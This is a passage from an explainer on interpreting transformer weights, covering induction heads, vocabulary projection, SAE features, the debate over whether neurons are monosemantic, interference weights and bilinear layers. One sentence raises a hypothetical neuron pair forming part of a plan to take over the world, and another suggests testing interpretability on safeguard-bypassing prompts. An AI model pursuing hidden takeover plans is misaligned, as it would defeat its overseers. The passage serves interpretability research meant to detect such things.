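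The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A single head that helps the model to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither table can represent which preposition goes with which noun. A slightly raised chance of "keep in bay" would look like noise in the model's outputs, so this is one of the better examples of finding something by reading weights that researchers would probably not have thought to test.

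### A test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. If an OV circuit has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. In the colour example, the combination "red minus blue" has an eigenvalue of 4, and the other two eigenvalues are 0.

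A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In one of the researchers' one-layer models, the eigenvalues suggested that 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, which agreed with what they saw when inspecting the tables by eye.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. For example, if attending to token A changes the scores of A and B by −1 and −2, and attending to token B changes them by +3 and +4, the matrix of these changes has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to A lowers A's own score. Positive eigenvalues only show that a head copies on average, since their sum equals the sum of the effects that tokens have on their own scores. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible and treat the test as strong evidence rather than proof. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and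 tense from nearby words, and it is not obvious whether this should count as copying.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" qualifies its claim to understand one-layer models. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables of weights for token pairs are far too big for anyone to keep in mind, much like a giant linear regression. Individual entries can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for a pair of tokens only because another head already does the same job.

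### How two heads form an induction head

In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head can use what a first-layer head has written to the stream. It can use this information in its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues measured each kind of composition from the weights. For keys, the measure is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the later head, W_OV = W_O W_V belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product in the numerator is a matrix of virtual weights. It is zero if the later head reads only from directions that the earlier head does not write to. The researchers subtracted the value that they would expect for random matrices, and in the model they studied, this left significant composition only through keys, and only between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads.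 The first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token.

Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer heads induction heads. These heads continue sequences that have occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Ada Moss" and later "Ada" again. At "Moss", the previous-token head records in the stream that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the key at "Moss", which contains this information, so the head attends to "Moss". Its OV circuit then copies the token, which raises the score of "Moss" as the next token.

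If this account is right, both the relevant part of the QK circuit, which must match identical tokens, and the OV circuit, which must copy, should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had extremely positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had picked out these heads partly because of their strong composition, but strong composition does not have to be positive, so the test was not circular. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language does not help.

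A software bug caused an error in the original paper by rearranging a product of matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the measure above. The program had in effect computed how much of a head's query came from the same part of the stream that the previous-token head moves, which singled out induction heads and filtered out other composition. The corrected figures still showed the link between induction heads and the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

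Elhage and colleagues report that large language models also form many induction heads by the same basic mechanism. But they expected their method to explain only a small part of these models, because it leaves out the MLP layers, which many attention heads interact with.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents us from multiplying straight through it, except in specially designed networks such as those with bilinear layers. We can still read the two sides of each neuron separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer, without biases, as a sum over its neurons:

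MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key kᵢ contains the neuron's input weights, which determine when it is active. The value vᵢ contains its output weights, the direction it adds to the stream. Multiplying vᵢ by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, which suggests what next words the neuron promotes.

In a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, Geva and colleagues found the training text that activated each neuron most and checked whether the next word was the top token for the neuron's value. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Matches were more common for the values with the most confident predictions. For 46 of the top 100, the predicted token was the next word in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. One value's top token was "part", which came next in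 92% of its neuron's 50 texts, including one that ended in "owing in large".

The vocabulary therefore gives useful information about some neurons but little about most of them. The poor results in the lower layers may mean that these layers represent information differently from the final one. Neurons also act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron.

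*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all the main weight matrices of GPT-2 medium, including the MLP keys and the attention matrices in every layer. For attention, this produces tables of token pairs like those of Elhage and colleagues. These tables are exact in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model they rely on the assumption that the whole residual stream uses the same directions as the vocabulary.

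The translation between the stream and the vocabulary was also approximate. An exact translation requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but people can only read the top few tokens out of 50,000, and with the usual inverse those few tokens represented the original vector badly. The transposed embedding matrix worked better in practice, although it is not a true inverse.

Dar and colleagues tried to show that the vocabulary space is useful as well as readable. They projected the weights of two copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starting points, onto the vocabulary. Each layer of one model matched the corresponding layer of the other. They also used the vocabulary to transfer a classifier of film reviews from one model to another that had never learned the task. The transferred classifier reached 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for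 guessing, but in only 30% of cases.

### Singular value decomposition

Vocabulary projection requires a list of directions to project. In an MLP layer, the neurons provide these directions, but attention heads have no neurons. Dar and colleagues used each head's internal dimensions instead, and found that the parts of its matrices corresponding to the same dimension tended to project to related tokens. These dimensions are somewhat arbitrary, though, because one could mix them in W_V and undo the mixing in W_O without changing what the head does.

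Singular value decomposition (SVD) depends only on the product of the two matrices. It writes any matrix as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u, with strength σ. The directions that it reads from are all at right angles to each other, and so are the directions that it writes to. For the head that copies colours, the decomposition has a single term with strength 4, and both directions are (0.71, −0.71), or "red minus blue". Millidge and Black applied SVD to the output-value and MLP matrices of GPT-2 models in 2022, and reported that many of the resulting directions matched groups of related tokens. The directions that Gentile and colleagues found in CLIP, such as the one for shades of red, come from a similar decomposition.

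The right angles are a problem if the network uses superposition. Consider again three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a matrix that reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction. Together, the three contributions multiply every vector in the plane by 1.5. SVD can return only two directions here, and any two at right angles fit equally well, so the result doesn't reveal the three features. No other decomposition of this matrix alone could recover them either, because two features at right angles, or four evenly spaced ones, would produce the same matrix with suitably adjusted strengths. The missing information has to come from activations or from the rest of the network.

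Voss and colleagues had a related difficulty when they factored InceptionV1's weights in a different way. The factors were sometimes polysemantic themselves. They no longer lined up with the neurons, where the nonlinear function acts, and this made the analysis much messier.

### Interpreting dictionary features from their weights

Several recent methods use weights to interpret the features of an SAE or a transcoder, but this extra dictionary may not always be worth having. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (NeurIPS 2025) compared SAE features with the MLP layers' own value vectors on current interpretability benchmarks. Their scores covered a similar range, with SAEs slightly better in some respects and the MLP vectors better in others, and the two yielded different features. This suggests that any study of SAE features should include the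 model's own neurons as a baseline, which few had done.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, are more optimistic about SAEs. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, and checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens were related. They counted a feature as semantic only if the tokens were spelled alike, the model represented them as similar, and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed had "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

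On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The claim that about a quarter of SAE features directly predict output tokens is based on these figures, but they depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold so that half of the features would pass it at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The pattern across layers was much more stable, with high rates at the beginning and end of the Gemma models and lower rates in the middle.

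Ablation provides better evidence that the features that pass affect the predicted tokens. Liu and Deng ablated 100 of them in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each with a feature of similar size that was active at the same place but had failed the tests. The feature that passed had the larger effect on its top token in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change in the token's score was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

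Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas Gemma uses one matrix for both. Almost none of Llama's early features predicted output tokens, while over half of those in the last layer did. The pattern reversed when Liu and Deng instead multiplied the encoder directions by the embedding matrix to see which input tokens activate each feature. Someone who looked only at output tokens might therefore have dismissed the early features as meaningless.

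Many features that fail these tests may still help direct attention, a role that a list of tokens would not reveal. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices and found features that should make a position attend to very few others, or attract attention from many. Ablating these features typically changed the predicted attention at least 43 times as much as ablating comparable ones for queries, and at least 9 times as much for keys.

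WeightLens, the method Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed for transcoders, checks its candidate tokens by running the model. One reason for this check is that superposition produces interference weights, which can be strong but irrelevant to what the model does. WeightLens found a description that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

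On about 250 features per layer, WeightLens descriptions did as well as or better than activation-based ones at specifying inputs that activate a feature. They did worse at covering everything a feature responds to, probably because many features also depend on context. The method had particular trouble in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where most features in layer 12 respond to very specific patterns spread over several words. Activation-based descriptions were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe, so running the model on more text does not by itself solve the problem of context.

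## Why is it hard to read weights one by one?

Anyone with a copy of a model can look up a single weight, but working out what it is for is hard for two reasons. First, the neurons it connects may not represent anything in particular, in which case the connection doesn't either. Second, even when it is clear what both neurons represent, a strong connection between them may contribute nothing useful to the model's behaviour. Many researchers treated the first problem as a settled fact about neural networks until a public argument about it began in October 2026. The second problem is less well known but may be harder to solve.

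### Do neurons have a single meaning?

If a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a positive weight from it to a later neuron could mean that the later neuron responds to cats, cars, or both. Such polysemantic neurons limited what Olah and colleagues could read from InceptionV1, and they are the main reason researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders. Several recent results suggest, however, that neurons are better units of analysis than most of the field had assumed.

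Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After the start of a sentence such as "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the two scores. They then kept only the neurons with the largest contributions (the circuit), set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the gap remained on 40 new pairs. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 when every neuron is at its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit is kept, the circuit has a faithfulness of 3.8/4 = 0.95. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the gap if the circuit is complete.

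Circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, so they were about as sparse as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs to the residual stream, whose dimensions are arbitrary. Switching to the neurons' own values made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the difference came from how each neuron's contribution is estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages many gradients between two versions of the input and tends to be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, and then needs only one gradient calculation.

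This experiment shows that a few neurons are enough for the task, but not that each has a clear meaning. A circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons could pass both tests, because their other meanings would never come up in sentences about parents and managers. Arora and colleagues give some evidence about meaning from another task, where the model must work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer.

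Cammarata, who worked on the InceptionV1 circuits with Olah and is now at Goodfire, makes a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In most recent models, an MLP layer computes each activation by multiplying two numbers, so a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative would therefore count as two clean poles.

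Cammarata also thinks that he and others misread the original evidence. He now believes that the most famous example, the neuron for cats and cars, detects V shapes. IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. The InceptionV1 circuit that seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons was the only one of its kind that the group ever showed. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and that he knows of no other example.

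He thought the seemingly arbitrary mixing was mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up related uses as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's strongest evidence is probably his retraining experiments. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks mixed unrelated concepts because they had run out of neurons, the small versions should have been full of such mixtures.

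The 90% figure is weaker evidence, because Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret, although some readers compared the two. Hindustan Times's *AI models may not be so opaque after all* makes a fairer comparison by using the same model. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons have one main meaning. That is still far more than 1.7%, though the standard for judging a neuron has changed along with the tools.

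*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports more systematic measurements on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. The researchers traced which earlier parts of the network caused the strong activations and which later parts used them, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

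They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a simulation could reverse.

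These studies mostly examine what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic, look instead at the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

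They also moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This supports reading output weights by projecting them onto the vocabulary. Input weights are still hard to read. For example, the "John" neuron's input weights have to detect clues about both password cracking and the Bible, and knowing that the neuron adds "John" doesn't tell us how to separate the two.

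In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is partly a disagreement about words, because two people can agree on everything that activates the "do it yourself" neuron and still disagree about whether it has one meaning. But the loose definition matters for reading weights, because a label is only useful there if it lets someone predict what a connection will do, and a broader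 label makes that harder to predict.

Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if they can explain some of it. In Hindustan Times's version of his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. A forum post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a similar worry about the texts that Goodfire used. It proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A model could lose a rare behaviour entirely while its average loss rose by far less than 2.9%.

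Neurons in recent language models seem to be much easier to interpret than the work of 2020 to 2023 implied. Whether they can be used to explain a whole network is a separate question, which depends partly on the weights between them.

### How interference creates misleading weights

In InceptionV1, training could adjust the connection between each pair of neurons in adjacent layers separately. A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons or features using it, so training cannot set the virtual weights between those neurons or features independently.

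Suppose that an early layer writes three unrelated features, "red", "seven" and "French", to a stream with two dimensions, and that a later layer needs to read each of them. The network gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

red = (1, 0)

seven = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The virtual weight from "red" to "seven" is the dot product of their directions, 1·(−0.5) + 0·0.87 = −0.5. Every pair of different features has this same virtual weight because the angle between their directions is always the same.

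| From early layer | To "red" | To "seven" | To "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "seven" | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "French" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Connecting "red" to "French" doesn't help the network, so training would set the six negative numbers to zero if all nine could vary independently. They can't, because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Someone reading the table would see a fairly strong negative weight from "red" to "French", which would look exactly like a learned rule that red things are not French.

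These weights do harm only if the features occur together in the data, because a ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is present.

Interference gets worse as the number of features grows. With five evenly spaced directions in the plane, each feature has a virtual weight of about +0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two, which is nearly as large in magnitude as the intended weight of 1. A ReLU alone doesn't remove the positive interference, but adding a bias of −0.31 would remove it when only one feature is present.

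### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define an interference weight as a virtual weight between interpretable parts of a model that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Until recently, researchers had demonstrated these weights only in toy models, where they knew in advance which connections should exist. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for them in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and computer code.

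Their model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and can process texts of up to 1,024 tokens. They chose such a small model because it allowed the most accurate measurements, and because tokens already have known meanings at both the input and the output. Only the MLP layer needed an added dictionary, so they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for it. They kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, so the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

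Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, or 5,120 in total.

| Connection | Size of table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs directly to output scores | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs directly to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to output scores | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to inputs, for attention patterns | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
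| Inputs through attention to output scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs through attention to features | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the original 2.9 million parameters, so these values can't all vary independently. For example, the embedding and unembedding matrices determine all 16.8 million direct connections from current tokens to next tokens, but they contain only about 2.1 million numbers, which the model also uses for everything else it does.

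The model correctly completes the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE, which appeared in its training data in the capitalised titles of academic papers. After "IN" it predicts "E", although none of the three routes to the output ranks "E" first. The direct route ranks " Mrs" highest, the attention layer "ely", and the MLP layer "ATION", which would make the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model gets the right answer because "E" scores fairly well on all three routes.

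The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If the model could learn each virtual weight separately, there would be no reason for this one to be large, so Turner and colleagues attribute it to the compromises that the narrow stream imposes.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate weights like this one from useful weights, Turner and colleagues measured two things. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average amount by which the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of one token, the formulas are

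effectiveness = average of ½ w² s² p(1 − p)

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·t]

Here s is the activation at the start of the connection, which for a token is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. p is the probability the model gives the target token, and t is 1 if that token comes next and 0 if it doesn't. The first formula approximates the change in the model's whole distribution of predictions.

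A large weight can have little effect. As an invented example, suppose the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 3, the weight from "IN" to "E" is 1, and the probabilities are the same every time "IN" appears.

| | "IN" to "utions" | "IN" to "E" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives the target | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| How often the target comes next | Never | 20% of the time |
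| Effectiveness when "IN" is present | 0.00045 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness when "IN" is present | −0.0001 | +0.065 |

The weight to "utions" is three times as large but less than a hundredth as effective, because other parts of the model have already made "utions" very unlikely. The weight to "E" does harm 80% of the time, when some other token comes next and removing the weight would lower the loss by about 0.135. But when "E" does come next, removing it would raise the loss by 0.865, so the weight helps on average. Mixed effects like these are typical, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight is helpful on average.

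In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, and it was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top of the list and "E" rose to second, behind "T". The other leading tokens were also plausible capitalised endings.

Large weights sometimes reflect what a feature does and sometimes mislead. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly promote pieces of Chinese characters. Another responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

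Even an accurate weight can mislead when read in isolation, as with a third feature, which responds to line breaks in computer code. Its strongest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the same positions also affect it through the attention layer, and the two effects nearly cancel. Read alone, the positive weights suggest that the feature tracks how far into the text the model is. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from other kinds of blank space. The attention layer detects code about as strongly for other blank space as for line breaks, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other blank space. The researchers had to combine several sets of weights and check the feature's behaviour on real text to work this out.

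Across the whole model, the most effective weights were reliably helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range, and the least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. This is roughly what training should produce, since correcting a weight that strongly affects the predictions reduces the loss much more than correcting one that barely affects them.

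All these measurements require data. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens and, for a sample of weights, helpfulness on a billion. The weights alone would not have been enough to identify the one to "utions" as interference. Because the measurements depend on the data, a weight that is harmful on this training data might be useful on other kinds of text.

### Why removing interference does not make the model sparse

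Turner and colleagues hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse model that people could read directly. They removed weights, starting with the least effective, and tested the model on new text. Its loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for random guessing.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | About 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | About 99 million | 0.01 nats |
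| 85% | About 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing weights by size instead of effectiveness did much worse. So most virtual weights are dispensable, and effectiveness is a good way to find them. But even after removing 85%, someone would still have to understand about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Removing 99% leaves about as many weights as the original, but it badly hurt the model's performance.

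A better measure of which weights to remove would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, and tens of percent were still helpful after excluding those too close to zero to be sure. But most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller set would contain about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number. That many might be acceptable if each one were easy to understand, but finding them would require measuring helpfulness for all 331 million, and the effect of removing many weights together may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

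Turner and colleagues suspect the main problem is the choice of units. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to come before tokens that begin one. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, expressing this rule token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful. The same rule takes only one weight between two units that stand for "ends a word" and "begins a word", plus 2,000 weights to specify which tokens belong to each group. A model can therefore look dense in terms of tokens even if its rules are simple. Some of the transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too, so the two obstacles to reading weights are not fully separate.

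Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, neurons in different layers of a transformer must still communicate through the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them should also contain interference. Turner and colleagues expect the same of the components found by parameter decomposition.

### Tracing circuits one prompt at a time

Interference was the original reason Anthropic's researchers began to study circuits one prompt at a time, using attribution graphs, instead of trying to explain the weights for all inputs at once. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as identifying features and then working out how they interact. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, and a virtual weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing. Suppose two layers have 4,096 features each, of which 40 are active at a given token. There are 16.8 million virtual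 weights between the layers, but only 40 × 40 = 1,600 connect active features at that token.

Anthropic's researchers noticed that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had no further evidence at the time. A graph for one prompt automatically leaves out such weights, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance which of them are interference.

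The method does not remove every interference weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is used whenever "IN" appears, so it would still affect the predictions for ACETYLCHOLINE, even though other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

Anthropic also tried a compromise between single prompts and raw weights, adjusting each virtual weight according to how its two features are active together over a large body of text. Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness gives results quite similar to this older approach, and note that their own measures would be hard to apply to the largest models. For now, tracing a single prompt is easier, but the graph covers only that prompt, so a researcher who has traced how a model completes ACETYLCHOLINE cannot assume that it completes other words the same way.

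## Can networks be trained so that their weights are easier to read?

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the weights are readable, so some researchers have tried changing the networks themselves. A bilinear MLP drops the nonlinear function that prevents us from multiplying an MLP layer's weights together. A weight-sparse transformer has so few nonzero weights that a person can follow some of its individual connections. Bilinear layers perform about as well as ordinary ones, but a weight-sparse transformer needs far more compute to match an ordinary model's ability.

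### Bilinear MLPs

In most recent language models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out the function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write its activations as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An output matrix then combines these activations, as in any MLP.

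Each neuron computes (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are its rows of W and V. Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms that each contain a product of two inputs. The same is true of any weighted sum of neurons, so the layer's output along any chosen direction is

y = xᵀQx

The matrix Q comes from the weights alone. Its entry in row i and column j says how strongly inputs i and j jointly affect y. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, we can average the two matching entries and make Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix always splits into eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

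y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This formula is exact, and each term depends on only one eigenvector, so we can study the terms separately.

Take a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which computes x₁x₂. Its symmetric Q has ½ in the two off-diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

y = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

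| Input | First term | Second term | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can tell from Q, without running the neuron, that it works as an AND gate. Connections also cannot disappear through cancellation, unlike in the expanded weights of the network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, because Q is zero only if y is zero for every input.

### Bilinear layers on images and text

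Pearce and colleagues first trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits, using the score of each digit as the output direction. They could display the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues mattered, and keeping only a handful for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

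The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained without added noise relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used this flaw to make a network misread digits, with masks they constructed by hand without running the network first.

A public challenge asked people to discover the hidden rule that a classifier had learned, which was whether an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The people who solved it needed the dataset and a hint. When researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task, a single eigenvector revealed the rule. But the method does not work on the challenge's original network, so the bilinear version may simply have been easier to solve.

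Language models are harder because their middle layers have no obvious output directions. For a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs and used the weights to work out how input features combine. In a circuit they say they cherry-picked, one output feature promotes words such as "good" after a "not". It activates strongly only when a negation feature and a feature that promotes words such as "bad" are both active. Its Q has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), the same pattern as in the AND gate above.

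They had more systematic results from models with up to 335 million weights. For most SAE features, an approximation using two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the feature's activation, counting only inputs that activate the feature. This simplicity depends heavily on the SAE, though, and not only on the model's weights. In one layer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when they trained the SAE 16 times longer, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed.

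Relying on SAEs also revives doubts about whether SAE directions are the ones the network uses. Eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, so they could be as misleading as SVD when many of them matter.

Depth causes a further problem. One bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, two layers produce products of up to four, and ten produce products of up to 1,024. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also replaces the nonlinear part of attention, so a whole transformer becomes one large polynomial. For a deep network, the full table of the polynomial's coefficients can be too big to write out. Some calculations, such as measuring how similar two networks are, need only the much smaller tables for each layer, but measuring similarity does not explain what either network does.

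Bilinear models, whose weights are easier to read, perform nearly as well as standard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that a small bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for a standard model trained on the same data, and the gap vanished when both had the same training time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, found that bilinear and standard MLPs performed about equally in models with roughly 500 million weights. Replacing attention as well required about 4% more data.

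It may be possible to make an existing model bilinear instead of training one from scratch. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. After further training on 400 million tokens, its loss was only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), which notes that deployed models still use nonlinear layers, may therefore be too pessimistic in concluding that a bilinear model must be trained from scratch.

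### Weight-sparse transformers

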